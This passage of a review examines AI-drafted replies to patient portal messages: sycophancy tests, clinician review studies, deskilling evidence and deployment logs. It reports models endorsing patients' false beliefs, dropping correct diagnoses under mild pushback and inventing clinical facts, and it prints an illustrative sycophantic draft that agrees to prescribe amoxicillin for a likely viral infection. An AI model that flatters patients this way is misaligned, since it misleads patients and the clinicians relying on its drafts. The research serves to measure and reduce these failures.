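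These models are old, which may explain part of the difference from Ping's 2.53%. The kind of message probably also matters. Ping's users stated a belief and asked a question, so a model could correct the belief just by answering. Chen's users asked for work that made sense only if the belief was true, so a model could do the work without addressing the belief. Patients write both kinds of message, such as "I think antibiotics cure colds, is that right?" and "Please send amoxicillin for my cold."

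### From chat to a reviewed draft

None of these experiments used a clinic's drafting system, and some of the risks they found are less likely to arise there. Repeated pressure is the clearest example, because a patient who writes only once cannot apply it. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations written to elicit sycophancy. Of the failures it cites, 94% came after the model's first reply.

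A patient may write back to resist her doctor's advice, for example by saying "I really don't think I need the scan." If the software sends the model the whole thread, the model might draft a reply that softens that advice in the doctor's own name. None of these studies tested this case, but a mild objection was enough to change most models' diagnoses in Manoranjan's experiment.

Tests of false premises apply more easily to patient messages because they need only one message. Suppose a patient writes, "Since you said I can stop my blood thinner before the flight, should I wear compression socks?" A draft that answers only the question about socks would leave the dangerous plan to stop the blood thinner unaddressed. If the doctor never said this, the last clinic note might show it, but not every system sends that note to the model. The clinician who reviews the draft may remember the conversation,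 but the draft gives her no particular reason to recall it.

Warm wording doesn't seem to make bad advice more persuasive. In one of Cheng's experiments, some participants read a friendly, human-sounding reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. The tone made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, while agreement changed both. Whether they thought a person or an AI had written the reply also made no significant difference. The experiment was about quarrels, not illnesses, and patients may defer to their clinic in a way that people don't defer to a chatbot. Still, the result suggests that if a draft accepts a patient's false belief, such as the calf patient's that it's "just a cramp", deleting the kind sentences would do little to prevent over-reassurance.

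### A request for amoxicillin

Suppose a patient writes that she has had a blocked nose and green mucus for four days, can't sleep and is worn out. She is sure that it's another sinus infection. Amoxicillin cleared up the last one, so could the doctor please send some to her pharmacy? A sycophantic draft might read:

> I'm so sorry you're feeling this worn out. You know your body best, and it's great that you spotted the signs of a sinus infection early. Since amoxicillin worked so well for you last year, it makes sense to use it again. I'll send the prescription to your pharmacy today. I hope you can rest and feel better soon!

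Every sentence in the draft is pleasant, but the draft presents the patient's guess as a diagnosis. It uses "You know your body best", which sounds like respect for her feelings, to support a claim about bacteria. The draft can't prescribe anything by itself, but it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, because a clinician who disagrees has to delete most of the message and write the disappointing part herself.

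This reply is just as kind:

> Four days of this without sleep sounds miserable, and I can see why you'd want what you took last time. This early on, though, it's most likely a virus, even with green mucus. Amoxicillin doesn't work on viruses, and it could give you a rash or diarrhoea. Saline rinses may ease the blockage. Have you had a fever, or bad pain in your face? If so, please call us today. Please also call if you aren't improving by day ten, or if you start to improve and then get worse.

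The second reply acknowledges her exhaustion and explains why her request was understandable, then disagrees about the cause and gives a reason. Unlike "it makes sense to use it again", which is true only if she has a bacterial infection, "I can see why you'd want it" is true either way. A clinician can check any warm sentence by asking whether it would still be true if the patient had the facts wrong. The question about fever and facial pain also allows for the possibility that the patient is right.

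### Remedies that researchers have measured

Several changes to the model or its prompt have reduced sycophancy in tests, but none of them came free of problems.

| Remedy | Improvement | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that it may refuse and should recall the facts first (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the illogical requests and explained the error, up from none | GPT-4o-mini refused only 62% |
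| Fine-tuning on 300 examples of good refusals (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 requests about cancer drugs it hadn't trained on, up from 12 | It complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests |
| Putting the verified answer in the prompt (Ping and colleagues) | Endorsement of false claims in a first message fell from 3.73% to 1.34% | After pushback, it fell only from 7.80% to 6.30% |
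| Medical fine-tuning (Manoranjan and colleagues) | A medical version of Gemma changed its diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about close distractors, against 79.2% for the ordinary version | It still adopted an invented disease 26.2% of the time |
| An instruction to put accuracy first (*FIGS*) | Sycophancy fell in all eight models | The models more often failed to acknowledge feelings that deserved it |

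Chen and colleagues consider their fine-tuned models well balanced because the models complied with most reasonable requests and explained their refusals. But the fine-tuned Llama3-8B turned down eight of the 20 reasonable requests, and turning down even a quarter would be at least a nuisance in a clinic.

Of the remedies, supplying the right answer is closest to what drafting systems already do when they add chart data to the prompt. Ping's result probably overstates the benefit, because the prompt contained the verified answer to the user's question. A chart might show that the patient with the calf problem takes a contraceptive pill, but it won't include the conclusion that her leg needs a scan.

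The instruction to put accuracy first is easy to add and worked on current models, but it also made them fail to acknowledge feelings more often. About half of the new failures in *FIGS* were severe. In a smaller test of four models, a three-sentence version of the instruction caused more of these failures in three of them, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth still did so in two. The instruction may still be worth using for drafts that a clinician will review, because a missing "I'm sorry, that sounds frightening" is easy to notice and takes seconds to add, while a false premise is much harder to spot. It is less suitable for a chatbot that answers patients directly, because nobody is there to add the sentence.

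Tone could also vary with the message. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* found that matching the tone to the task worked better against sycophancy and dishonesty, while training for warmth raised empathy more consistently. Neither approach was best on every task. UW Health's single prompt for all its specialties would have made it difficult to match tone to task. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but haven't tested this.

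Hospitals could adapt the researchers' experiment to test a drafting tool before switching it on. The researchers asked each question with and without a wrong belief attached, so any extra errors had to come from the belief. A hospital could take a few hundred old portal messages, add a plausible mistake or an unwarranted request to a copy of each, and have clinicians compare the tool's replies to the originals with its replies to the altered copies.

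## Simulations of clinicians editing drafts, and the evidence on lost skill

Even a carefully tested drafting tool will produce some drafts that sound kind but contain errors. The clinician who reviews a draft is usually the last person who can catch an error before the message is sent. Researchers have used invented patients to test how well clinicians catch these errors, so that a missed one harms nobody.

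### A hundred invented cancer patients

*The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 wrote 100 short cases about people with cancer, each with a question about a symptom, and an oncologist corrected them for realism. Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send. Each doctor worked on 26 cases, for 156 assessments in all.

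The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words. GPT-4's drafts averaged 169, and the doctors' edits shortened them only to 160. In 77% of the assessments, the doctors said the draft made them more efficient. But in 11 assessments (7.1%) they thought the unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. Gaps in medical knowledge were less often the cause.

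The edited replies' similarity to the drafts is more worrying than the 7.1%, because a doctor who spots a dangerous draft will presumably correct it. When two other physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, the edited replies had much the same mix as the drafts, and a clearly different mix from the replies the doctors had written themselves. Compared with those replies, the drafts contained more education, self-care advice and backup plans. They had fewer instructions to come in, urgently or otherwise, and fewer explanations of what the doctor would do next.

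Lack of time is an innocent explanation for part of this. A busy doctor leaves out patient education when she would have to type it, but keeps it when it is already on the screen and correct. That accounts well for what the drafts added, but not for what they lacked, because a doctor who would have written "come in today" has no good reason to leave it out of an edited reply.

The drafts also made the doctors' replies more alike. When two doctors answered the same case without a draft, they barely agreed on what to include (a score of 0.10 out of 1). When they edited the same draft, their agreement rose to 0.52. Patients may benefit if the advice they get depends less on which doctor is on duty. But if doctors agree because they followed the same draft, they will tend to make the same mistake when the draft is wrong. Chen and colleagues ask whether such a tool supports doctors' decisions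 or makes decisions for them.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the resemblance, anchoring and automation bias. They often occur together but call for different remedies.

Anchoring is the tendency for later judgements to stay close to a first answer. Suppose the doctor of the patient with the sore calf would have ordered a scan today if she had written the reply from scratch. Instead, she first reads a draft that says soreness is common after flights and suggests a visit if the leg swells. She reads it carefully, decides it isn't urgent enough and changes the advice to a visit this week. Her edit improves the draft, but the draft's lower estimate of the danger has still led her to recommend less urgent care than she would have chosen on her own.

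Automation bias is a failure to check enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission and omission. A doctor makes an error of commission if she sends a draft's advice to rest and stretch although the chart lists a pill that raises the risk of clots, and an error of omission if she never asks about swelling because the question wasn't in the draft.

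More time per message might help a doctor who isn't checking the drafts. It would help less for a doctor who already reads carefully but is anchored by the draft. She would need to form her own view before seeing it.

Experiments on diagnosis show how strong these effects can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, which is too low to make them a dependable check.

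In a smaller study that is more relevant to the problem of a missing warning, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. People seem to look less carefully for dangers a machine hasn't marked when it has marked others.

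Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained physicians, so the course may still have helped a little. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians followed the same bad advice about as readily when they thought it came from a human expert. A respected colleague's draft might therefore mislead a reviewer just as much, but a language model can draft thousands of messages a week, far more than a colleague does.

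### Four planted errors

In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington received 18 patient portal messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third, similar to the draft to the calf patient, failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

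For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to respond adequately and 35% to 45% sent the faulty draft unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Five physicians caught the ketoacidosis, and only one caught all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use.

These figures also show that editing a draft doesn't prove that the physician checked it for errors. If 13 to 15 physicians missed an error and seven to nine of them sent the draft untouched, then between four and eight changed something and still left the error in. A hospital that counts edited drafts as reviewed would count these as successes, even though an edit may only delete a gushing first line.

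The experiment can't show that the drafts caused the physicians to miss the errors, because all 20 worked with drafts. Some might have overlooked the ketoacidosis even when writing a reply from scratch. The miss rates are also imprecise because there were so few physicians. For 13 out of 20 (65%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%.

The rate in a real clinic could be higher or lower. Physicians in a simulation may take less care because they know no real child is ill, or more care because they know researchers are watching. Biro and colleagues think the many good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. More than one in five drafts in the experiment were faulty, and this effect could be stronger in a clinic where fewer are.

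An illustration with an invented error rate shows what such results could mean for a hospital.

1. A model writes 10,000 drafts, and 1% of them contain an error like the four above. That makes 100 faulty drafts.
2. Clinicians review all of them and miss 65% to 75% of the errors.
3. So 65 to 75 faulty messages reach patients.

Nobody has measured that 1%, and the calculation assumes that clinicians send some version of every draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that staff at one New York health system used only 19.4% of drafts. At that rate, 13 to 15 faulty messages would reach patients if staff were as likely to use a faulty draft as a sound one. The real number would probably be even smaller, since clinicians at Stanford mostly discarded the worse drafts, though not the ones that lacked a warning.

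### When a draft makes the reply safer

Doctors also make mistakes when they write without a draft, and one experiment compared answers written with and without one. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change in its draft. Other surgeons in the study then scored the answers without knowing which method had produced each one.

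| | Written from scratch | Edited by hand | Changed by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Answers that the surgeon changed | n/a | 24% | 35% |
| Average time | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time if the surgeon changed the draft | n/a | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The answers that began as drafts also scored higher for accuracy and completeness. This is good evidence that a draft can improve a reply, at least for standard questions. The surgeons' own answers were about 15 words long, and one surgeon described constantly worrying, when writing from scratch, "Am I forgetting something?" But the questions concerned a planned operation and came without a chart, so the surgeons had no missing facts to look up and seldom had to decide how urgently a particular person needed care,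 which is where the most dangerous errors in Chen's and Biro's drafts occurred.

According to the table, a surgeon who edited a draft by hand took 50 seconds, about as long as one who wrote the answer from scratch. Nearly all the time saved came from drafts that the surgeons left unchanged, on which they spent about 21 seconds each. That is long enough to read 60 words but leaves little time to compare them with anything else. A clinic that buys drafting software to save time therefore has a reason to want its clinicians to change very little.

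Some of the surgeons left in advice they disagreed with. One draft told patients to wait a week before washing their hair in the bath. The surgeon would have said two weeks, but he left it because it was "not completely wrong". Another surgeon said of the drafts, "It changes our mindset." These are only remarks from group discussions, but they fit the description of anchoring fairly closely.

Doctors can also revise drafts very well when they know what the answer must contain. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, the intensive care study in which revised drafts scored much higher for empathy, health professionals also rated the revised versions highest for medical validity. Their median score was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for physicians alone and 3.5 for GPT-5 alone. Both the physicians who revised drafts and those who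 wrote unaided had a list of the clinical information each answer should cover. The list therefore can't explain the gap between the two groups, but it may well have helped the revisers notice what was missing. The researchers couldn't tell whether the draft, the revision or having two stages made the difference.

Clinicians who check dictated notes do well because they can compare the text with a consultation they remember. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician reading a draft reply to the calf patient has only two sentences from the patient, and perhaps a chart she hasn't opened. Even in dictated notes, reviewers find omissions harder to spot than wrong words. Chen and colleagues at Stanford, a different team from the one in Boston,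 point out that to catch an omission, a busy clinician must look beyond the patient's question and run through a checklist unprompted.

Clinician review is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a wrong name or a strange dose, but a weak one when the draft omits an instruction to come in today.

### Whether kind prose lowers vigilance

In Biro's experiment, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were empathetic. The experiment didn't compare empathetic drafts with plain ones, so it doesn't show whether the empathy made physicians more likely to miss the errors. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes clinicians more likely to defer to a model, but reports that none of the studies in the review tested this directly.

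Kind prose could have this effect in several ways. It makes the draft longer, and one of the eye surgeons complained of "a maze of information" in eight lines of text. It also makes the draft read like the work of a conscientious colleague, and people who are careful about a patient's feelings are usually careful about the facts. A doctor may even feel that a message with three caring sentences already treats the patient well. But a line such as "this must be worrying" might remind her that the patient is frightened and make her look again. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone didn't make bad advice more persuasive to laypeople, but they were reading about their own quarrels and had no duty to look for mistakes.

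Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving clinicians the same faulty drafts in a kind version, a plain version, and a plain version padded with harmless information to the length of the kind one. If clinicians missed more errors in the kind version than in the padded one, tone would explain the difference. If they missed equally many in both, but fewer in the short plain version, clinics could make the drafts shorter and still keep them kind.

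### Lost skill, missing skill and lapsed attention

Clinicians may also change in the long run. People use the word "deskilling" for several changes that would each need different evidence and remedies.

An experienced doctor might lose some of her ability to write to patients after several years of editing drafts, and a resident who has edited drafts since starting work might never acquire it. Both would write poor messages when the software was down.

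A doctor might also keep the skill but stop attending to each patient, because an acceptable answer is already there. One of the eye surgeons said he answers questions about swimming differently for villagers, who swim in borewells, and people in cities, who swim in pools. A surgeon who approves a general answer about swimming has no occasion to think of borewells, even though he still knows about them and would probably write as well as ever if the software went down.

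Attention could lapse in the first week, while losing a skill presumably takes much longer. Inattention might also lead to the other losses, since people tend to learn little from work they don't think about. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports two problem-solving studies in which people who stayed mentally engaged while using AI did better on their own afterwards. These studies can't establish that engagement caused the improvement, because more capable or interested people may both engage more and perform better.

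### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known study of lost skill in medicine is about colonoscopy, not messages. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose results Sánchez reviews, examined how doctors' performance without the software changed after they had begun to use it.

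Researchers compared 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is equivalent to about one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for every 17 examined.

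The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. The unassisted examinations before and after its introduction were of different patients, and the season or workload may also have changed. The drop remained after adjustment for recorded differences, but adjustment can't account for unrecorded ones. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over more than a thousand procedures.

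A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

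| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish study's best estimate, although the two studies counted different growths. The evidence for the inexperienced doctors is weaker because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. They were also gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

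Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when they did their unassisted examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The drop in Poland may therefore be temporary. If this pattern is real, it looks more like lapsed attention than lost skill. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the software was on. Doctors who have got used to looking less may keep doing so with the next patient, and start searching again once they have stopped using the software for good.

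The colonoscopy evidence applies to writing to patients only by analogy. Finding an adenoma is a visual task whose result a pathologist can confirm, and there is no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate for kind, clear messages. Colonoscopy software also marks a spot for the doctor to judge, whereas a draft supplies both the judgement and the words. And doctors who edit drafts still talk to patients, so they keep practising most of the skills involved in clinical empathy. The skill most at risk is probably the narrow one of working out what a patient fears from a few typed lines and writing a short reply in one's own words.

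There is very little direct evidence about that skill. Sánchez searched four databases for research on diagnosis and found only one direct test of what clinicians can do unaided after using AI, the Polish study. Recent studies of communication have mostly examined the opposite effect, whether a model can make people better at it.

### Models as coaches

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 American adults to comfort a chatbot that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or whose parent had cancer. Each participant had three four-minute conversations. Between conversations, some received written feedback from a model on what they had said, some watched two short videos by a human expert, some got both, and some got neither.

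Relative to no training, the feedback raised an overall score for expressed empathy by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55, and both together by 1.26. Participants learned to ask more questions, acknowledge feelings and show that they had understood. They mostly used their own words, copying a full phrase from the coach in only 1.3% of the conversations that followed its feedback. When the researchers had several models write the comforting messages, these resembled one another far more than people's did. Clinicians may therefore keep their own style if a model coaches them, but start to sound alike if they send its drafts.

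Despite the average improvement, only 22% of participants with the coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those without training. GPT-4o both gave the feedback and scored the results, so participants may partly have learned to respond in ways that it scores highly. However, human raters usually preferred the conversations that it scored higher. The experiment took about 20 minutes and did not test participants again later.

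The scoring also suits conversations between friends better than medical ones. It deducted points for unsolicited advice, and about a quarter of the coach's comments discouraged giving advice. A patient who asks whether to worry about her calf wants advice, and a clinician who had learned to withhold it would be more dangerous than one who was curt.

Kumar and colleagues also found that people's ratings of their own empathy had almost no relation to how much empathy they expressed. After the conversations, 87% thought they had shown a good deal of understanding, but the model rated only 9% as having done so effectively. A clinic therefore can't rely on doctors' own reports to find out whether they are losing the skill. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) tested SOPHIE, a program that lets people practise with a simulated patient. Afterwards,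 71% said their communication had improved, but the same doubt applies to these self-ratings. Nearly half also found it hard to feel real empathy for an AI patient.

Other tools help while a person is writing. One is HAILEY, which Ashish Sharma and colleagues (not the eye hospital team) tested in 2023. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* reports that it substantially increased users' empathetic responses. A better message written with help is useful to the person who receives it, but it doesn't show that the writer has learned anything.

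### Letting the clinician write first

Howcroft and colleagues propose using a model only as an "empathic enhancer" that rewrites the clinician's own answer. The clinician then has to read the patient's message to write that answer. She also judges the urgency before she sees any machine text, so the text can't anchor her judgment.

In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) tried this at the Mayo Clinic with 163 real messages from men who had had prostate cancer surgery. Several models rewrote the physicians' replies to make them more empathetic while keeping their meaning. Llama and Qwen models, which also did some of the rewriting, judged the rewritten replies more empathetic in over 90% of cases.

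The rewriting also changed some of the medical content. Two urologists read the versions by Llama-3.1, a small open model, and flagged 32 of the 163 (about 20%) for possible inventions or inaccuracies. Of these, 13 added follow-up that the physician hadn't recommended, 11 contained clinical assumptions or factual errors, and four added needless advice, such as a remark about a better-cushioned bicycle seat. The remaining four gave false assurance or caused unnecessary fear.

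Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate of their models, rewrite the replies at three levels of warmth. When they asked for more empathy, a smaller share of the medical facts in the rewrite had support in the physician's original.

| Instruction | Facts with support in the original |
|---|---|
| Empathic | 91% |
| Highly empathic | 80% |
| Extremely empathic | 78% |

As the warmth increased, the model lost hardly any more of the physician's facts, but it added new ones, especially to the shortest replies. This is a problem because a blunt five-word reply is the kind a busy doctor would want a model to soften. Given "Come in today for a scan", the model could easily add a sentence about how common calf pain is.

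A stricter prompt improved accuracy. With it, 93% of the facts in the edited replies had support in the physician's original and almost none of the original's facts were missing, though the replies were a little less warm. This was tested on only 14 general questions. Luo and colleagues also report that models writing without the physician's reply reproduced fewer than 40% of its facts, and conclude that editing is safer than drafting. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a draft with different but correct facts would count as a failure. Anchoring is a stronger reason than these scores to have the clinician write first.

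Even then, somebody has to read the result, and the clinician may be less alert to errors in text she thinks of as her own. But she knows what she meant, so she should notice if the model invents a follow-up visit. She also keeps practising how to judge a problem and decide what to do, but leaves the kind wording to the model. If a clinic wants to preserve that wording skill, a coaching tool that comments on her reply and makes her revise it herself would be better, though it would take more of her time.

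### A trial of drafting and skill

A hospital system could settle much of this by randomly assigning its clinicians to three ways of working for a year. One group would write replies unaided, another would edit drafts, and the third would write short answers for a model to rephrase. All of them would answer invented patient messages without AI before the year began, at several points during it, and three months after the software was removed. Some of those messages would be urgent without sounding urgent, like the one about the calf.

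Raters who didn't know each clinician's group would check whether each reply recognised the danger, asked for missing facts and gave a clear instruction. Former patients with similar problems would rate how well understood they felt. If clinicians who edited drafts did worse during the year but recovered afterwards, their attention had lapsed. If they were still worse three months later, they had probably lost some skill. To find out whether new doctors fail to acquire the skill, the hospital would have to assign residents to groups at the start of training and follow them for longer.

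The trial would need to be large, but not impossibly large. Suppose that clinicians writing unaided recognise 70% of urgent messages, and that a fall to 60% would be worth detecting. A simple comparison would need about 350 answers to urgent messages in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. If each clinician answers ten urgent messages, and answers from the same clinician are slightly correlated (0.1), each group would need about 670 answers. That requires 67 clinicians per group, or roughly 200 across three groups.

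The hospital should also slip a few faulty drafts for invented patients into the inboxes of the group that edits drafts. A clinician who writes excellent messages might still approve a bad draft after only a glance, and a test of her writing alone would not show this.

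## Observation of drafting systems in use

So far, the evidence on everyday use comes from clinics that have adopted drafting tools outside a trial. Their record systems log when a clinician opens a message, whether she starts from the draft and when she sends the reply. These logs cover real patients and workloads, but they contain much more about clinicians' time than about patients' health. Guo and colleagues found 35 studies of machine-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, but most used simulated messages or old ones without patients' names.

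### The first pilots

Garcia and colleagues gave drafts to 162 Stanford clinicians for five weeks in 2023. The clinicians used about 20% of the drafts and spent as long on their messages as before. Yet their average score on a short workload questionnaire fell from 61 to 47, according to *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout*. Some clinicians complained that the drafts were wordy or sounded robotic. The pilot had no comparison group, so part of the drop may have come from the novelty of the tool.

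UC San Diego's pilot in the summer of 2023 had a comparison group. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reports that physicians with drafts took longer to read messages, replied no faster and sent longer replies. One of them liked the drafts' empathic tone because "it makes me feel better sending it" (Tai-Seale, 2025, in the talk *Automated Response Technology Integrated into EMR and Patient-Physician Communication*). Another said the replies still sounded very robotic.

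UC San Diego's *Study reveals AI enhances physician patient communication* says the empathetic first draft relieves physicians' mental burden. That is plausible, but it is a benefit to physicians, and the pilot didn't measure what patients thought.

### A draft for every message in New York

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* covers 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They started from the AI draft in 19.4% of cases. As the prompts improved, use rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians.

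The system drafted a reply to every incoming message, although staff never answered 80% of the messages. Many of those were presumably thank-yous, or requests handled by phone or by refilling a prescription. NYU's Stern School of Business reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, but says that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the 24-second saving.

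1. Out of every 100 drafts, about 20 belong to messages that get a reply.
2. Staff start from the draft in 19.4% of those replies, which is about four.
3. At 24 seconds each, four drafts save about a minute and a half.
4. The other 96 drafts save nothing. If somebody glances at each of them for one second, the minute and a half is gone.

This assumes the 19.4% refers to messages that got a reply. It also assumes the drafts caused the saving, though staff may have used them for easier messages. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports the researchers' suggestion that future systems should draft replies only to messages likely to benefit.

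TechTarget reports that physicians favoured concise, neutral drafts, while support staff favoured warmer ones. The researchers suggested tailoring the tone to the user's job. That might please the staff, but a patient with a sore calf is equally frightened whether a doctor or an assistant opens her message.

TechTarget also reports that drafts allowed clinics to pass more messages to support staff. This may spare doctors some work, but the person checking a draft about a painful calf may then have less training to notice that it lacks a warning.

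### Writing faster and reading longer in Groningen

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues followed 100 clinicians at their hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, for 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians sent 919 replies and started from the draft for 529 of them, or 58%, about three times the New York rate. But only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, kept a substantial part of the draft, which the researchers defined as a word-overlap score of at least 10%. The two hospitals may therefore differ less than the threefold gap suggests.

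| How the clinician replied | Replies | Time before starting the reply | Time writing | Total time | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank screen | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s | 34 |
| From the draft, keeping little of it | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s | 37 |
| From the draft, keeping 10% or more | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s | 54 |

(The figures are medians, so the two stages don't add up to the total.)

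Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing, but they took 19 seconds longer to start because they had to read the draft as well as the message. The net difference of four seconds could easily be due to chance. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 53-word draft takes 13 seconds to read. That leaves six seconds for looking anything up, unless clinicians did so while editing.

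Replies based on a draft took the same amount of staff time but were about 60% longer. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that longer messages may convey more empathy and detail, but warn that very long ones could overwhelm patients or obscure the main point. Clinicians who used a draft of more than 78 words needed 198 seconds in all, compared with 117 seconds for drafts of up to 42 words. The longer drafts may have taken more time because they answered more complicated questions.

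Use of the drafts varied widely between specialties. Orthopaedic clinicians started from the draft for all 27 of their replies and neurologists for 95% of theirs, but oncology clinicians did so for only 15 of 70. The researchers suspect that prompts shared by every specialty suited some kinds of question better than others. People with cancer may also write about fears that a generic draft handles badly, but the study didn't ask clinicians why they rejected drafts. With so few replies, a few doctors' habits could also explain the differences.

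### What counts as an edit

The Groningen team measured edits with ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1, two scores from computational linguistics that count the words two texts have in common. ROUGE-1 mainly measures recall, the share of a reference text's words that reappear in the other text, while BLEU-1 mainly measures precision, the share of the other text's words that come from the reference.

Suppose a model drafts this reply, which is 14 words long:

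> I'm sorry your calf is sore. You can wait until Monday to be seen.

The table shows what happens to both measures if the draft is the reference and a clinician sends one of three replies.

| Reply sent | Share of the draft's words kept | Share of the reply's words found in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry your calf is sore. You can't wait until Monday to be seen. | 13 of 14 (93%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
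| You can wait until Monday to be seen. | 8 of 14 (57%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Please come in today so we can scan your leg. | 2 of 14 (14%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

The first edit reverses the advice and might save the patient's life, but it barely changes the recall score. Deleting the sympathy and leaving the dangerous advice in place changes it much more. The third reply is unrelated to the draft but still shares the words "can" and "your" with it. A hospital that tracks only word overlap therefore can't tell whether its clinicians are correcting medical advice or cutting polite language.

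The full BLEU formula also lowers the score of a text shorter than its reference. The second reply would score 47% instead of 100%, and a clinician who kept ten words of a 50-word draft and added nothing would score about 2%. This may explain why, in the Groningen results, the replies that supposedly kept under a tenth of the draft had a median ROUGE-1 score of 58%, while replies written from a blank screen scored 16%. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues treat this group as clinicians who might have clicked the draft button by mistake. Some of them had probably trimmed the draft heavily instead, in which case more than 227 replies relied on a draft.

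The figure for "words adjusted" was 18% when clinicians kept a good part of the draft. It needs even more caution because it compares only the lengths of the draft and the final message, so a clinician who replaced every word with a different one would be counted as having adjusted 0%.

### The Dartmouth conversations

Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth compared drafts with clinicians' replies by meaning instead of wording. For each sentence of a clinician's reply, a model searches the draft for matching content. The clinician would have to add whatever the model can't find and delete any unmatched content in the draft.

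Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the research as a study of 146,000 conversations on a portal that uses AI to draft replies. The conversations were real, but the researchers generated the drafts afterwards, for research, and the drafts never reached a clinician's inbox. The researchers used nearly all the conversations to train models, and tested the drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. The study is therefore good evidence of how far drafts differ from clinicians' replies, but it doesn't show what clinicians do with drafts on a working day.

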